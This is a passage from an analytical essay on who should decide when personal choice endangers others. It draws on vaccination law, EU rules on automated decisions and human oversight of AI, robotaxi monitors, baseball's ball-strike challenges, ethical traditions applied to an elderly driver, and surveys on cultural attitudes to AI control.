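The leading American case, *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), concerned an adult who refused vaccination. During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused because he had reacted badly to a vaccine as a child, and a court fined him $5. The Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that a community may protect itself against an epidemic that threatens its members, and that the Constitution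 doesn't free anyone from all restraint at all times. His reasoning is close to Mill's harm principle, since he upheld the fine because of the danger to Jacobson's neighbours.

The Court also set limits. It warned that judges would have to step in if health rules were too arbitrary or oppressive, and it suggested that the law should exempt an adult whom vaccination would seriously harm. Nobody vaccinated Jacobson by force, and he could refuse by paying a $5 fine. School requirements, which the Court upheld in *Zucht v. King* in 1922, similarly let parents refuse the vaccine, but their child then can't attend school.

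Most states have since waived even that penalty for parents with religious or personal objections. How much harm this does depends on how many parents use the exemption. Let $R_0$ be the number of people whom one patient would infect if nobody were immune, $v$ the share of people vaccinated and $e$ the share of vaccinated people whom the vaccine protects. One patient then infects, on average:

$$R = R_0\,(1 - v\,e)$$

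Outbreaks die out if $R$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. For measles, $R_0$ is usually estimated at 12 to 18, and two doses protect about 97% of people. Georgetown CCF's *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions* (2026), an analysis from a children's health policy centre, reports that the share of kindergartners with both doses fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26. If those shares applied to everyone a patient met, and $R_0$ were 12, $R$ would have risen from 0.92 to 1.24.

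A fall of less than three percentage points can therefore be enough for outbreaks to spread instead of dying out. One family's refusal endangers almost nobody where nearly everyone else is vaccinated, but it becomes much more dangerous once many neighbours have refused too. Unvaccinated families often live near each other, so vaccination coverage in some places falls below the threshold long before national coverage does.

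Georgetown CCF attributes the whole rise in vaccine exemptions since 2019–20 to non-medical exemptions. According to the American Hospital Association's notice *CDC reports increase in kindergarten vaccine exemptions*, 4.2% of kindergartners had an exemption of any kind in 2025–26, up from 3.6% a year earlier. About 280,000 kindergartners had no record of both measles doses.

The United States had 59 measles cases in 2023, 285 in 2024 and 2,289 in 2025, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026), and the 2026 total had passed the 2025 figure by July. AHA's *U.S. measles cases in 2026 now highest in 35 years* (2026) reports that 93% of the patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status. The country has lost the elimination status it had held since 2000 because the virus no longer circulated continuously. In Pennsylvania, an outbreak had reached 1,638 cases by 23 November,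 and nine residents had died of measles during the year. Not all of this harm comes from exemptions, since some patients were babies or adults, and some children miss doses without an exemption.

States have reacted to measles in opposite ways. California abolished non-medical exemptions from vaccine mandates in 2015 after an outbreak that began at Disneyland, and New York did the same in 2019 during its own outbreak. Florida has been trying to loosen its rules, and in September 2025 its surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, promised to end every vaccine mandate in the state and said that forcing one on people "drips with disdain and slavery", according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Takes Steps to End All Vaccine Mandates in the State* (2025).

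The legislature did not pass the governor's proposal in 2026, so the health department proposed removing the vaccine requirements it could remove by itself, which cover hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. The measles and polio requirements are in a statute and would remain. The department's first draft also extended the religious exemption to moral and ethical beliefs, but it later dropped that change, as Sexton (2026) reports in *Exemption for moral, ethical beliefs zapped from DeSantis administration's proposed vax rule*.

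Family doctors and others have challenged the proposed rule, and a judge will hear the case on 14–18 December, according to WUSF's *Hearing for physicians' challenge to end vaccine requirements set for Dec. 14-18* (2026). Florida's requirements therefore still stood in early December 2026. Officials who want to end them mostly cite freedom, but they may not represent parents' views. A national poll quoted in KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida* found that 81% of parents supported school vaccine requirements.

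### European rights to human involvement

Two European laws reserve a role for people whether or not they decide better than machines. The older one is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. A bank's automatic refusal of a loan is a typical example.

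A company may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human intervene, give her side of the story and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

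Article 22 developed from a French law of 1978 and an EU directive of 1995, not in response to a disaster. The drafters of those earlier laws worried that officials would treat a computer's output as objective and stop thinking for themselves. The rule also fits the argument that people owe each other a human decision, since the right belongs to the applicant, not the bank's employee.

The right to contest decisions could raise or lower their accuracy. A loan applicant may know something the software missed. But people usually contest refusals, so a review can correct a wrongly refused loan and will rarely catch a wrongly granted one. If a sympathetic employee reverses a correct refusal, the bank bears most of the loss.

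Companies can also avoid the rule by adding a person who changes nothing. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls this "quasi-automation" and gives the example of border police who search passengers picked out by an algorithm. The officers are free to ignore its suggestions, but an EU border guard has only 12 seconds on average to judge a traveller. The EU's highest court made the rule harder to avoid in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

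The newer law, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have checked it separately. Police and border authorities are exempt from this two-person check if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

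Article 14 did not yet apply in December 2026. An amendment to the Act, in force since July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products covered by EU safety law. The original general date was 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it isn't a case of knowingly accepting worse decisions. It is based on the assumption that an overseer who can override a system will make it safer. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest that this assumption is often false when the system is better than the person. But Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to replace the system's answer with her own, so she can comply by leaving a good system alone.

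### Human monitors in Minneapolis

In September 2026, four members of the Minneapolis City Council proposed putting a licensed driver in every driverless car. Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, reports that these "safety monitors" would have had immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and would have earned at least the minimum wage. No other American city had proposed anything similar.

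The council passed the rules, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed them because he saw them as a back-door ban on companies like Waymo. On 15 October, seven members voted to override the veto, two fewer than needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Supporters say they will try again. Waymo was still testing its cars in the city with people behind the wheel and had not started taking passengers.

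The sponsors had two motives, and only one of them, safety, depends on how well the cars drive. Safety is a stronger reason in Minneapolis than in most places, because Waymo's good record comes from cities with hardly any snow. Its cars also blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut. A council could reasonably want a person at the wheel for a winter or two.

It is less clear whether a monitor could help in an emergency. Wagner cites research in which drivers took about 10 seconds to regain basic control from an automated car and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. A paid monitor watching the road might be faster, but few crashes give even 10 seconds' warning. She would be more useful for slow problems, such as a car that has stopped in the middle of a junction.

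The employment motive is to protect the thousands of people who drive for companies like Uber and Lyft. A monitor would serve this purpose even if she never touched the controls. If several winters of data showed that cars with monitors crashed just as often as cars without them, someone concerned only with safety would drop the requirement, but someone concerned with jobs would keep it.

Neither motive has much to do with individual autonomy, and passengers would lose the option of riding without a monitor. One supporter, council member Robin Wonsley, spoke of putting "workers and local government in the driver's seat", which is a claim to collective rather than individual control over the industry.

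### Wrong calls in baseball

Major League Baseball tolerates human errors that it could easily correct. When a batter doesn't swing, the home-plate umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area over the plate between roughly the batter's knees and the middle of his body. Cameras now track every pitch, so a machine could make all of these calls. The league began using one in 2026, but only for appeals.

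The umpire's call stands unless the batter, pitcher or catcher challenges it immediately, in which case the machine's call is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right, according to ESPN's *2026 MLB ABS challenge system tracker* (2026). Teams that have run out get another challenge only in extra innings.

By mid-June, players had made 4,452 challenges, and 53.3% had succeeded, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*. Catchers were right 59% of the time, batters 47% and pitchers 35%. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* found that three weeks into the season, players were challenging 2.6% of ball and strike calls and winning 54% of those challenges. So about 1.4% of all calls changed. On the rough assumption that umpires get 6% of calls wrong, more than three-quarters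 of their mistakes stand.

A wrong call can lose a team a game but injures nobody, so the league could choose the kind of game it wanted. Commissioner Rob Manfred said a key reason for the system was that players strongly preferred challenges to full automation. Full automation would also have ended the catcher's art of making a doubtful pitch look like a strike. The choice has little to do with the umpire's autonomy, because players can get his calls overturned in front of the whole stadium and he has no power to overrule the machine.

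The challenge system is an efficient way to correct the errors that matter most. Since a failed challenge uses up one of a team's chances, players have a reason to save them for important moments. A similar rule would suit decisions about loans or medical bills, where the person affected can object in time, but not decisions made while driving, which can injure a pedestrian before he has a chance to object.

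### What predicts who decides

Four features might explain why people kept some of these decisions and lost others: how fast someone must decide, how visible the victims are, how much better the machine or expert is, and who would lose power. The table leaves out Article 14, which does not apply yet.

| Rule | Time to decide | Visibility of victims | Human disadvantage | Who would lose power | Who decides |
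|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Seconds | High, many at once | Large | Pilots and controllers | Machine |
| Speed assistance in cars | Seconds | Low, scattered | Large | Private drivers | Driver |
| Limiters in lorries | Seconds | Low, scattered | Large | Lorry drivers and their employers | Machine |
| School vaccination | Weeks or longer | High during outbreaks | Large | Parents | Parents, usually at a price |
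| GDPR Article 22 | Hours or days | Low | Varies | Companies and public bodies if humans decide | Human, with exceptions |
| Minneapolis proposal | Seconds or less | Low for crashes, higher for lost jobs | Large on city streets, unknown in snow | Robotaxi companies if monitors ride along | Unsettled |
| Baseball challenges | Seconds | High, but only games are at stake | Small | Umpires and catchers | Umpire, unless challenged |

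Pilots must follow TCAS over a controller's instructions because two crews have to act together, and nobody can weigh two contradictory orders in half a minute. The short time alone doesn't explain the rule, since car drivers also decide in seconds and the EU lets them override their speed assistance. If driverless cars came to rely on each other as the two crews do, the case for letting a driver override her own car would be much weaker.

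Visible victims seem to affect when rules change more than how they change. Aviation regulators did little after a near miss but acted after the same cause led to 71 deaths. California and New York tightened their vaccine laws around the time of outbreaks. But Florida kept trying to loosen its requirements through the worst measles year in decades, perhaps partly because the vaccines it could stop requiring were for other diseases.

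The size of the error gap is a poor guide to whether rules take a decision away from people. A large gap may be necessary before anyone considers doing so, but it isn't enough. Carsten and Tate's estimates suggest that letting drivers ignore speed assistance will cause many avoidable deaths, yet drivers can still override it. Article 22 applies whether the software is much better than a human or much worse.

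The best predictor of these outcomes is who loses power. The clearest comparison is between the EU's rules for cars and for lorries, which share roads and endanger the same people. Regulators imposed a firm limit on people driving for work but gave private drivers a warning they can switch off. Pilots also lost a decision that was part of their job. Parents kept theirs, but in most periods the law has penalised them for using it, for example with a fine or the loss of a school place.

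This explanation also has problems. Most parents support school vaccine requirements, so people sometimes vote to limit their own choices. There are also only seven cases, nobody picked them at random, and their features overlap. Lorries, for instance, are both heavier than cars and driven for work.

If the pattern holds, governments will be slow to ban the commuter from driving, however strong the case, and quicker to charge her for the risk. Doctors are in a weaker position because their authority over treatment comes with their job, as the pilots' did. But a doctor often has days to act, rather than the seconds a pilot has, so a patient has time to ask for a human opinion. A rule that took the final say from doctors might therefore meet more resistance from patients than the TCAS rule did from passengers.

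## How ethical traditions weigh personal choice against harm to others

Existing rules mostly leave private drivers alone, but this reflects who has power and doesn't settle who is right. Writers in several ethical traditions have argued about when a person's choice must give way to other people's safety and who may enforce this. Their answers are easier to compare when applied to the same case.

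An 81-year-old widower drives about 3,000 miles a year, to the market and to see his friends. He is of sound mind, but his eyesight and reactions have worsened. A driving assessor estimates that, mile for mile, he is three times as likely as the average driver to kill someone. His usual route passes a nursery school. A driverless taxi would be safer, and he can afford it. His son and daughter beg him to stop driving, but he refuses.

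Families already have to weigh a relative's choice to drive against the danger to others. One relative interviewed for *Transition from driving to driving-cessation* used to fear that an elderly driver in the family would hurt a child from the daycare centre across the street, and was relieved when the driving stopped.

### Liberal individualism

Under Mill's harm principle, the danger to the father himself is no reason to stop him, but the danger to the nursery children is. His age doesn't change this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, any plausible account of basic autonomy must cover most adults, partly because autonomy is a barrier to unchecked paternalism.

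A driver's children may plead with him to stop driving but not take his keys. A licensing authority may take his licence if it has evidence about his own driving. To respect him, it would have to show him the evidence, let him contest it and offer him another test.

Liberals could still disagree about whether he is dangerous enough to be barred from driving. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions, his chance of killing someone outside his car is about 1 in 37,000 a year. The commuter's is slightly higher, because she drives more than three times as far. Anyone who would let her drive but not him has to explain why risk per mile matters more than risk per year. One reasonable answer is that a licence certifies that its holder can drive to a certain standard, and he no longer can.

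### Confucian remonstrance

Confucians think of a person as someone's child, and perhaps also a parent, spouse or official, with duties in each role. Filial piety is the duty to love, respect and serve one's parents. The son and daughter are therefore deeply involved in their father's decision, but they also rank below him.

In Confucian ethics, a child's first duty when a parent is about to do wrong is remonstrance, or respectful protest. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a disciple asks whether obeying one's father is enough to be filial. Confucius replies, "What words are these!" and explains that a son must protest against unrighteous conduct, because a father whose son does so will not sink into it (*Filial Piety in Relation to Reproof and Remonstrance*, translated by James Legge, Chinese Text Project).

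The passage doesn't cover what to do if the father listens but still refuses. *How Remonstration Fails* (Sarkissian, 2023) shows that other classical texts give conflicting instructions. The last column below applies them to the father's driving.

| Text | If the parent won't listen | What the son and daughter would do |
|---|---|---|
| *Ritual Record*, "Tan gong" | Serve him, conceal his faults and don't push back | Keep quiet about his driving |
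| *Ritual Record*, "Internal Regulations" | Protest again, gently, and don't resent him even if he beats you | Keep asking him to stop |
| *Elder Dai's Ritual Record* | Do as he does, as if it were your own idea | Give in |
| *Mencius* | Don't demand goodness from a father, because it may estrange you | Drop the subject before it becomes a quarrel |
| *Xunzi* | Disobey if obeying would endanger or disgrace him, or require a beastly act | Refuse to bring him the keys |

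Mencius tells of Kuang Zhang, who demanded goodness from his father and fell out with him so badly that his father would no longer let him come near. Kuang Zhang then sent away his wife and children and lived without their care for the rest of his life. The story is hard to interpret, but Sarkissian reads it as a warning against pressing a parent too hard.

Xunzi is much firmer, and quotes a proverb: "Follow the Way, not your lord. Follow *yi*, not your father." *Yi* means what is right. Some scholars use passages like these to defend Confucianism against the charge that it teaches blind obedience. Sarkissian is unconvinced, because Xunzi had relatively little influence on later Confucians. Zhu Xi, who was very influential, included in his primer for the young the claim that no parents in the world are wrong.

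Even Xunzi may not go as far as the family needs. A son who won't bring the keys is disobeying an order, but hiding them or reporting his father to the licensing authority goes further. Xunzi's first reason for disobeying is the danger to the parent, which Mill would reject as paternalism. But Xunzi also puts what is right above a father's wishes, and endangering the nursery children isn't right, so a follower of Xunzi could argue for reporting the father. A follower of the "Tan gong" chapter would cover up for him, leaving the children in danger. Because they love him, a driver's relatives may be the wrong people to decide how much risk strangers should bear.

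Confucians would also care about how the children help. In the same chapter of the *Xunzi*, translated in the Chinese Text Project's *Way of the Son*, a disciple asks why a man who calluses his hands farming to feed his parents has no reputation for being filial. Confucius wonders whether the man's conduct, speech or manner is disrespectful. A son who paid for his father's taxis but mocked his driving would have the same fault. The son would probably do better to drive his father to the market himself.

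### Family consent in Chinese medicine

In most of the classical texts, the child eventually yields to the parent. In Chinese hospitals, though, adult children often decide for a sick parent in the name of filial piety.

In *Family roles in informed consent from the perspective of young Chinese doctors*, Xu and Yuan (2024) asked 368 doctors aged 35 or under what they would do when a patient with a serious condition came with relatives. The older patients in the question were 60 or over and able to make their own decisions.

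| Whom the doctor would tell | Younger adult patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| The patient alone | 5% | 4% |
| The family too, unless the patient objects | 69% | 40% |
| The family too, even if the patient objects | 10% | 27% |
| The family first, who then tell the patient | 16% | 29% |

If the family asked, 80% of the doctors surveyed would agree to hide the condition from an older patient for the patient's own good. Of those who would tell an older patient's children about the condition, about half mainly thought it would help the patient decide well, while 12% mainly wanted to avoid disputes and blame. The doctors recruited each other for the online survey, so the figures may not hold for the whole country.

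Under China's Civil Code of 2021, doctors must explain treatment to the patient, and may turn to close relatives only if explaining it to the patient is impossible or inappropriate. Chen and Ye (2026), in *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent*, point out that the Code doesn't define "inappropriate" or limit when relatives may overrule a competent patient.

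Chen and Ye describe the worst known result, which occurred in the city of Yulin in 2017, before the Code. A hospital had required a 26-year-old woman to sign her decisions over to her husband. During a long labour she asked repeatedly for a caesarean section, but by their account her family would not consent. She died after falling from a fifth-floor window.

Confucian scholars disagree about family consent. In *Intimacy and Family Consent*, Lee (2015) defends it as natural because relatives share their lives and resources and have stronger duties to each other than to outsiders. Some parents want their children to decide. Most of the Taiwanese residents interviewed for *Cultural perspectives of older nursing home residents* declined to sign their own instructions about resuscitation. One, who had made every decision for his own parents, expected his children to do the same for him and said,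 "I don't want to do their job".

But filial piety can push children into choices their parents would hate. Li and Iong (2026), in *Who defines good and bad?*, describe relatives who insist on aggressive cancer treatment partly because choosing palliative care would make them look unfilial. Li and Iong want families to stay involved but put the patient's wellbeing and dignity first. Tan and Neo (2026), in *Revisiting the Confucian Objections to Beauchamp and Childress' Principle of Respect*, go further, arguing that overruling a patient violates the Confucian value of harmony. They say a family may decide if the patient has expressly asked it to, because delegating a decision can itself be an autonomous choice.

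If the father had asked his children to decide when he should stop driving, they would be carrying out his wishes by telling him to stop. He hasn't, so Tan and Neo's argument doesn't justify their overruling him for his own good. Family consent also can't settle whether he may endanger the nursery children, who belong to other families.

### Ubuntu

Ubuntu is a southern African idea of humanity, often expressed in the maxim that a person is a person through other persons. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has tried to turn it into a precise moral theory. Oyowe reports that Metz rejected several other readings of the maxim before settling on the principle that an action is "right just insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord" and wrong to the extent that it fails to develop community.

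On this principle, the father wrongs his neighbours even in a year when he hits nobody. Parents who see his car may start keeping their children off the pavement, and he keeps driving even though he knows why. A calculation of expected harm leaves out this damage to his relationships.

Forcing the father to stop driving would also cause discord, so someone who followed Metz would probably begin by meeting with him, his relatives and some neighbours to look for an arrangement he could accept. If that failed, the community could stop him, presumably through the licensing authority in a modern city. It would then owe him lifts and company, because leaving him alone at home would also be a failure of community.

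The danger is that "harmony" could come to mean that the majority gets its way. Suppose the father drove safely but his neighbours disliked seeing an old man at the wheel. Taking his keys might reduce discord, but it would be unjust. A defender of Metz could answer that real harmony includes caring about the father, so a community that bullied him would not have achieved it.

African philosophers have long argued about this. Ifeanyi Menkiti held that people become persons gradually, through life in a community, so an elder is more fully a person than a child. That would give the father's opinion great weight, but would also make his disregard for the community more serious. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye developed his own view in response to Menkiti's. He raised the worry that treating people as wholly the product of their relationships reduces their freedom to question what their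 community values. His more moderate view leaves the father more room to disagree with his neighbours but doesn't entitle him to endanger them.

### Islamic legal ethics

Islamic jurists have condensed many rulings into short legal maxims. One of the most important comes from a saying of the Prophet Muhammad, "no harm shall be inflicted or reciprocated", which uses two related Arabic words for harm, *darar* and *dirar*. *Framework for Harm Elimination in Light of the Islamic Legal Maxims*, by Muhsin, Amanullah and Zakariyah, lists six readings of the pair. On one reading, *darar* is starting a harm and *dirar* is returning it. On another, *darar* is unintended harm and *dirar* is deliberate harm, so people couldn't defend themselves by saying they meant no harm.

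Islamic law counts a harm only if it is real and excessive, results from negligence, arbitrariness or a violation of someone's rights, and damages a legitimate interest. The nursery children's safety is a legitimate interest, and a man who ignores his assessor's warning is arguably negligent. It is harder to show that the harm is real and excessive, since he hasn't hurt anyone and a jurist might not consider a risk of 1 in 37,000 a year excessive. But Islamic law also restricts activities that put others at risk, and jurists hold that people should prevent harm before it occurs.

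Owning the car doesn't help the father's case. Muhsin and colleagues explain that if a man's use of his own property hurts others, jurists weigh the harm against the benefit and can bar the use if the harm is greater. Under another maxim, harm to one person is tolerable if it prevents harm to the public. Kamali (2006), in *Legal Maxims and Other Genres of Literature in Islamic Jurisprudence*, gives the example of an ignorant physician. The law may stop him from practising although he is a competent adult and will suffer for it. The father is in much the same position, since he too is competent to run his own life but no longer drives well, and bad driving can kill people.

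Jurists and courts would have the authority here, rather than the father's children. Sachedina (2006) explains in *No Harm, No Harassment* that Islam has no organised church, so scholars define justice and the public good. Whoever intervenes must also do no more than is necessary. Kamali's example is that nobody should use a sword on a thief if a blow from a stick would stop him. A court might therefore limit the father to quiet roads in daylight before banning him from driving altogether, provided the limit kept the children safe. A neighbour whose gate he dented may claim compensation but may not slash his tyres in return.

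Islamic jurists disagree about protecting people from themselves. Most would let a court take control of an adult spendthrift's money. *Interdiction of Prodigal between the Interest and Humanity* (Aldershew and Dershwi) reports that Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century founder of one of the main schools of Islamic law, opposed this, although his two leading students sided with the majority. *The Interdiction of the Spendthrift* (Arabi, 2000) treats the disagreement as a classical debate about human rights. Abu Hanifa still put preventing harm to the public above individual freedom.

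Medicine has a similar debate. In *The Journey is Individual; You Are the Shepherd*, Alhusayni (2026) argues from within Islamic law that Saudi Arabia should base its consent rules on patient autonomy.

Scholars also disagree about whether a maxim alone can justify a ruling. Some say it can't, because maxims have exceptions and a new case could be one of them. Muhsin and colleagues think a qualified jurist may rely on a maxim if it fits the case exactly and doesn't conflict with the Quran or the Prophet's example. Quoting "no harm" is therefore not enough to settle the father's case.

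### Relational autonomy

Some of the strongest criticism of individualism comes from Western feminist philosophers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, many of them once distrusted the idea of autonomy because it seemed to assume a self-sufficient person unaffected by relationships. More recent writers have tried to rescue the idea through relational autonomy, the view that people become and remain self-governing through their relationships.

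Someone who held this view would ask what the father uses the car for. If it is his only way of seeing his friends, taking it away could limit his autonomy in far more than driving. The driverless taxi would preserve most of what he needs if he can use it comfortably. In *Transition from driving to driving-cessation*, relatives said that giving up driving was easier for older people who had other ways to get around and could afford them.

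His family's behaviour matters too. In *Relational Autonomy and the Social Dynamics of Paternalism*, the philosopher John Christman (2014) points out that people who want to override someone can affect whether that person is autonomous. If the son and daughter hid the assessor's report, answered every question for their father and kept telling him he was confused, he might really become less able to decide. They couldn't then fairly use his confusion as a reason to take over.

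None of this gives him a right to endanger the nursery children. A relational theory describes what people need in order to govern themselves, and for the children that includes being safe from death and injury. The licensing authority could still stop him from driving, but it should make sure he has another way to travel. His relatives would have no special authority, since they may be pressuring him.

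Relational theories can also harm the people they are meant to help. Some versions treat good social conditions as part of autonomy itself, so nobody can be autonomous without them. Khader (2020) argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* that these versions fail to limit paternalism and can reinforce oppression. If the father were poor, isolated and dependent on his son, he might not count as autonomous, and his son could cite this as a reason to ignore him. The least powerful people would then be the least protected from paternalism. It seems safer to treat the father's dependence as a reason to help him, without questioning his standing to decide.

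### Problems with "East versus West"

Dividing these traditions into an individualistic West and a relational rest of the world may be misleading. Andanda and Düwell (2024), in *Individualistic Versus Relational Ethics*, criticise Metz for drawing a similar contrast, arguing that he compares very different things. Kant and the utilitarians wrote books, while modern academics have reconstructed Ubuntu from mainly unwritten sources and borrowed categories, such as liberal and communitarian, from a twentieth-century American debate.

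Andanda and Düwell also think he misreads Western ethics. Kant asked people to put themselves in everyone else's position, and people who recognise each other's rights thereby form a community. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wanted to judge actions from the point of view of the universe, which is not an individualistic standard. Andanda and Düwell expect considerable agreement between traditions, because people everywhere are vulnerable and depend on others.

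The father's case mostly supports them. A follower of Xunzi and a liberal official would both try to keep him off the road, but two chapters of the same Confucian classic differ on whether his children may even protest. Abu Hanifa's distinction between wasting one's own money and endangering the public resembles Mill's and is about 1,100 years older. Western writers on medical ethics don't always insist on telling patients everything at once, either. Tan and Neo quote an example from the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who defend a doctor for withholding a worrying but inconclusive test result until she has repeated the test.

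The traditions still differ in some ways. Xunzi would see the danger to the father himself as a good reason to intervene, while Mill would not. The traditions also disagree about whether his children have any more authority over him than other people do. But these disagreements also exist within each tradition, so where someone comes from is a poor guide to what they would do about the father.

### A family's authority and a machine's

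An argument for letting a family, a community or a court overrule the father does not justify letting a machine do it. In the Taiwanese interviews, one resident said he left the decision about resuscitation to his son because his son cared about him. The father's children owe him care and will have to live with his anger, his neighbours will keep seeing him, and a court can be made to give reasons. Software may predict crashes better than any of them, but it has none of these relationships or duties.

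The machine's role also matters. If the father took a driverless taxi or had a computer measure his reaction times, people would still decide whether he may drive. But if his own car measured his reactions and permanently blocked him from starting it, the software would have made that decision.

Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and colleagues (2023), in *Respect for Autonomy in the Machine Learning Pipeline*, warn that responsibility can get lost in two ways when this happens. In a "responsibility gap", nobody answers for what the system does. In "agency laundering", the people who built or deployed the system shift their responsibility onto it. If the daughter chose the score at which the car locks and then told her father that there was nothing she could do, she would be laundering her own decision, and a Confucian could add that she had avoided the duty to protest to his face.

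Delegation doesn't solve the problem either. If the father asked his children to decide for him, he trusted them in particular. That wouldn't entitle them to pass the decision on to a carmaker's software without asking him.

A machine could still protect him from his family's biases. His son may want the car, and his daughter may be too ashamed to report him or too anxious to judge him fairly. A well-tested driving assessment would not be affected by these motives or feelings, and could show that he drives better than they think. The result should go to an examiner who can question it, and he should be able to ask for another test.

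If he is likely to hit a child this afternoon, there may be no time for any of that. Anyone who accepts that the danger to the children can justify stopping him has a reason to let the car lock itself for a day or two, until an examiner can see him.

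## How measured attitudes differ between countries

Each ethical tradition contains disagreements, so its texts are a poor guide to what people in a particular country would accept. Surveys, which measure attitudes directly, suggest that people in China are generally more willing than Americans or Europeans to let machines drive and to give them some independence. But the surveys don't show whether countries differ in how much harm to others people would accept to keep human control, because no study seems to have measured this in more than one country.

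### Control over AI in China and the United States

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a theory in cultural psychology that European Americans tend to see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while Chinese people tend to see themselves as connected to their surroundings and influenced by them. The researchers therefore expected European Americans to want more control over AI, Chinese people to want more connection with it, and African Americans, whose culture draws on both views, to fall in between.

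The participants were 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people, all surveyed online. Each participant read about one of six imaginary AI systems, such as one that manages a home or monitors endangered species. Participants then rated how important it was for people to control what the system does, and how important it was to feel connected to it. They also chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI.

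| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer AI that has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer AI that sets the terms of interaction | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The gap in how much the two groups valued control is fairly small, at about half a standard deviation. In a randomly chosen pair of one European American and one Chinese participant, the European American would value control more about 65% of the time. Cultural group explained 5% of the variation in ratings of control, compared with 17% for connection. The Chinese average was well above the scale's midpoint of 3, so the Chinese participants also wanted control, though less strongly.

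The Chinese participants were younger than the Americans and more of them were men, but adjusting for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI barely shrank the gap. The gap could still come from a response style, a habit of using rating scales in a certain way whatever the question. For example, someone who avoids the ends of a scale will seem to care less about control than she does. To explain the whole gap, this habit would have to pull Chinese answers about 40% closer to the midpoint, which would also make them much less spread out. But they were almost as spread out as the European Americans' answers (standard deviations of 0.91 and 0.93), so avoiding the ends of the scale is probably not the explanation.

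The larger problem is that nobody told the participants that the AI made better decisions than people, or that keeping control would hurt anyone. A person could rate control over a conservation system as very important and still give up that control after learning that the system saved more animals.

Later research gives mixed support to a divide between East and West. One review, *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots*, concludes that Asians accept algorithms more than Westerners do. Another, *AI and Culture* (Barnes, Zhang and Valenzuela, 2024), suggests that individualists may be more likely to see AI as a threat to their autonomy. But *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), an experiment in ten countries, found that people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil saw an AI system as more humanlike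 than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did. This result counts against the idea that East Asian ideas about the self make people feel closer to AI, because Japan and South Korea resembled Germany.

### Driverless cars in China, Europe and the United States

Polls on driverless cars show larger national differences. In *Autonomous vehicles*, the law firm Kennedys reports a poll of more than 6,000 people in six territories. Support for fully autonomous vehicles was 63% in China, 45% in Singapore and 28% in the United Kingdom, the lowest of the six.

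More recent British polls are just as negative. In January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether fully driverless cars should be allowed on British roads. Assuming the results are listed in the order of the question, 20% were for allowing them, 62% were against and 18% were unsure. On the same assumption, 23% were willing to ride in one and 68% were unwilling. In a separate YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 85% would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one at the same price and convenience, close to the American figure of 78% for a similar question.

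Opposition seems milder in London. A survey for the London Assembly (2026) found that 42% of Londoners opposed introducing driverless taxis, but the different wording makes this figure hard to compare with the national one.

Much of the gap between China and the West may come from beliefs about safety. In an older survey by TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, nearly half of respondents in Germany and the United States expected completely driverless cars to make roads less safe, compared with 24% in China.

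Just Auto's *Chinese trust autonomous more than the rest of us* reports that respondents to the same survey in all three countries wanted to decide for themselves when to drive and when to let the car drive. Overall, 78% agreed that a person must be able to take full control in an emergency, with stronger agreement in Germany and the United States than in China.

Not everyone in China shares this enthusiasm. In *Oldest old's travel mode choice and new mobility technology acceptance*, a very small study of people in advanced old age, more than half of the Americans said they would be comfortable driving an autonomous vehicle. None of the 21 Chinese people who answered showed significant interest. Thirteen of them wouldn't have been comfortable driving an ordinary car either, so their answers may reflect discomfort with driving more than with automation.

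The 2021 World Risk Poll surveyed about 125,000 people in 121 countries. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe* reports that 65% would not feel safe in a car without a human driver. The share who said they would feel safe did not exceed 45% in any country.

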